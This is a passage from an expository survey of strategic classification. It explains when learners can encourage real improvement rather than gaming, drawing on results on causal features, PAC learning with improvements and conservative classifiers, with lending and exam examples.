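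They prove that this difficulty can't be avoided. Suppose a method could take any data and any costs, and either find a classifier that encourages improvement or report that none exists. Suppose also that we know which pairs of variables in a set are directly linked, but not which variable in each pair is the cause. For each pair, we treat one variable as the label and set the costs so that people can change only the other. If the method finds a classifier that raises the label, the other variable is the cause; otherwise, the label is the cause. Running the method once per pair therefore reveals every direction. (The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average.) Observational data alone generally can't reveal these directions, so they can't be enough for such a method either.

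The same argument applies to building an outcome-monotonic cost, if "more qualified" means a real change and not just a better-looking record. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* stresses that these arguments are not hardness results. A company could run an experiment, for example by paying some employees to contribute to open source and then testing their skill.

Checking whether the classifier uses only features that cause the label is also not enough to tell whether it encourages improvement. An exam score doesn't make anyone skilled, but a rule based on scores still encourages improvement if studying is the easiest way to raise them. The same rule encourages cheating if buying the answers is easier.

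### What makes a class learnable when people improve

When labels are fixed, the VC dimension of the induced class determines how much data the learner needs. But if people can really improve, two classifiers can accept the same people and still have different losses, because they lead those people to different inputs. The VC dimension of the induced class then no longer determines whether a class is learnable.

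Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, show that learning can become much easier when all changes are real. In the threshold example, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 then has an error of exactly zero. A learner can publish the lowest qualified score in her sample as the threshold. That score is never below 0.6, and with 44 examples there is a 99% chance that it is at most 0.7. Ordinary learning guarantees only that the error is close to zero.

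A class of infinite VC dimension can also be easy to learn. If everyone can move to any input, the learner needs only one qualified example. She accepts only that input, so everyone moves to it and becomes qualified.

Learning can also become harder. In one of Attias and colleagues' examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. People in the middle range, from 1/4 to 3/4, can't change their scores, and all of them are qualified except at one unknown score b. Everyone else is unqualified but can move anywhere. The learner may accept any union of two intervals. The induced class has a VC dimension of only 4, so a modest sample would be enough if labels were fixed. But no sample will contain b. If the learner accepts at most half of the middle range, she wrongly rejects at least a quarter of the population. If she accepts more than half, she has at least an even chance of accepting b.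 Under the model's assumptions, everyone outside the middle range then moves to b and is unqualified there. Her expected error is at least 25% in both cases.

This example shows that a finite strategic VC dimension is not enough, although Attias and colleagues use it only for the ordinary VC dimension. Their example for the strategic version is the class with the 1/16 bound from the section on manipulation graphs. The proof for this class has a gap, because it moves people who are already accepted, while in the model they don't move. Both examples depend on the pessimistic assumption that people choose the worst input the classifier accepts. If people chose at random among accepted scores, they would never choose b.

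### Why caution pays

Under that assumption, wrongly accepting even one input is dangerous because many people may move to it. Wrongly rejecting an input often does no harm, since the people there can move to an accepted one. A good learner therefore publishes the smallest classifier in its class that accepts all the qualified examples. Attias and colleagues prove that this rule works for every class that is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two classifiers in the class, some classifier in the class accepts exactly the inputs that both accept. Thresholds and rectangular boxes have this property. Everything the published classifier accepts is truly qualified, so everyone who moves to get in becomes qualified, and the usual number of examples is enough.

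*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* gives the exact condition under which a learner who must publish a classifier from her class can learn, whatever changes people can make. The class must have finite VC dimension. In addition, whenever a sample includes at least one unqualified person and some classifier in the class fits it, one of the fitting classifiers must accept only inputs that all the other fitting classifiers also accept.

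Linear classifiers with two or more features fail this condition, because no single line accepts less than all the other lines that fit. Shrivastava and colleagues show that these classifiers are still learnable, from a number of examples proportional to the number of features, when the changes people can make are restricted. They assume that each feature has a fixed price, that raising a feature never makes anyone less qualified, and that the learner either knows how qualification depends on the features or can estimate it. Learnability therefore depends on what people can do as well as on the class.

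If the learner may publish any classifier, it can succeed by memorising the sample, even though memorising is a standard example of failure in ordinary learning. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* shows that a rule which accepts only the qualified inputs in the sample can succeed for classes of infinite VC dimension, provided people can move in every direction and the sample leaves no large gaps.

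But almost every qualified person would then have to move, and neither paper counts their effort as an error. Cautious rules therefore strengthen the first objection. In the threshold example with real changes, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 are equally accurate, and the learner's only reason to prefer 0.6 is its lower social burden.

### Using only features that cause the outcome

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask when a learner can do well by ignoring every feature that merely correlates with the label. Suppose a bank's borrowers with family support repay if they earn at least £20,000, and its other borrowers repay only if they earn at least £30,000. The bank sees income but not family support. It could use education as a clue to family support, but people might then get a diploma that doesn't make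 them any more able to repay.

Instead, the bank can lend to everyone who earns at least £30,000. If people can raise their incomes by £10,000, everyone whose repayment was uncertain reaches £30,000 and will repay. Those who can't reach it wouldn't have repaid, so the bank makes no mistakes. The bank still makes no mistakes if people become willing to raise their incomes further. But if they can add only £5,000, the bank wrongly rejects supported borrowers who earn between £20,000 and £25,000.

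Góis and colleagues prove this for any number of causal features, provided that more of each always helps and people can move far enough to remove the uncertainty. Where some uncertainty always remains, they prove a weaker result about classifiers trained on original inputs. The loss after people respond is bounded if the classifier uses only causal features, but unbounded if it also uses non-causal ones. Using only causal features doesn't always lower the loss, since the discarded features may still carry useful information.

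They also reply to Milli and colleagues. In the short term, people lose on average when a learner starts to anticipate their responses, because the learner accepts fewer of them. But someone who gets a mortgage they can't repay may later lose their home. If such harm is large enough, people gain on average from the stricter rule. Less harm is needed for this if the rule leads some of them to improve instead of gaming.

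This average can improve even when qualified people are worse off. In the threshold example with fixed labels, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 benefits people on average if being wrongly accepted eventually does people more harm than good. The whole gain goes to unqualified people who avoid that harm, while qualified people have to do more than before to be accepted. So incentives can be aligned in this sense without resolving the complaint about social burden.

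### When labels can be treated as fixed

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) splits the features into those that affect the label and those that only correlate with it. If the classifier uses only correlating features, and people change only the features it uses, the objective that lets labels change reduces to the standard one, which holds them fixed. Whether the fixed-label assumption holds therefore depends on the changes people would make in response to the rule. It fits a parent who buys books that nobody reads, a spammer who rewords a message and a Kenyan who sends fewer texts to look richer. It also fits labels that were settled before the rule came out, such as whether a past insurance claim was honest.

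The fixed-label assumption doesn't suit exam preparation, job training or paying off debt, where the same action changes both the record and the person. A learner who is unsure whether people will game the rule or improve can still train for gaming as a cautious default, but Shrivastava and colleagues' guarantee covers only changes that never make people less qualified. Attias and colleagues mention an athlete who trains for strength to pass a selection test and loses the endurance that the team needed. The fixed-label loss would count accepting her as a success because she was qualified before she responded to the rule, even though she no longer is.
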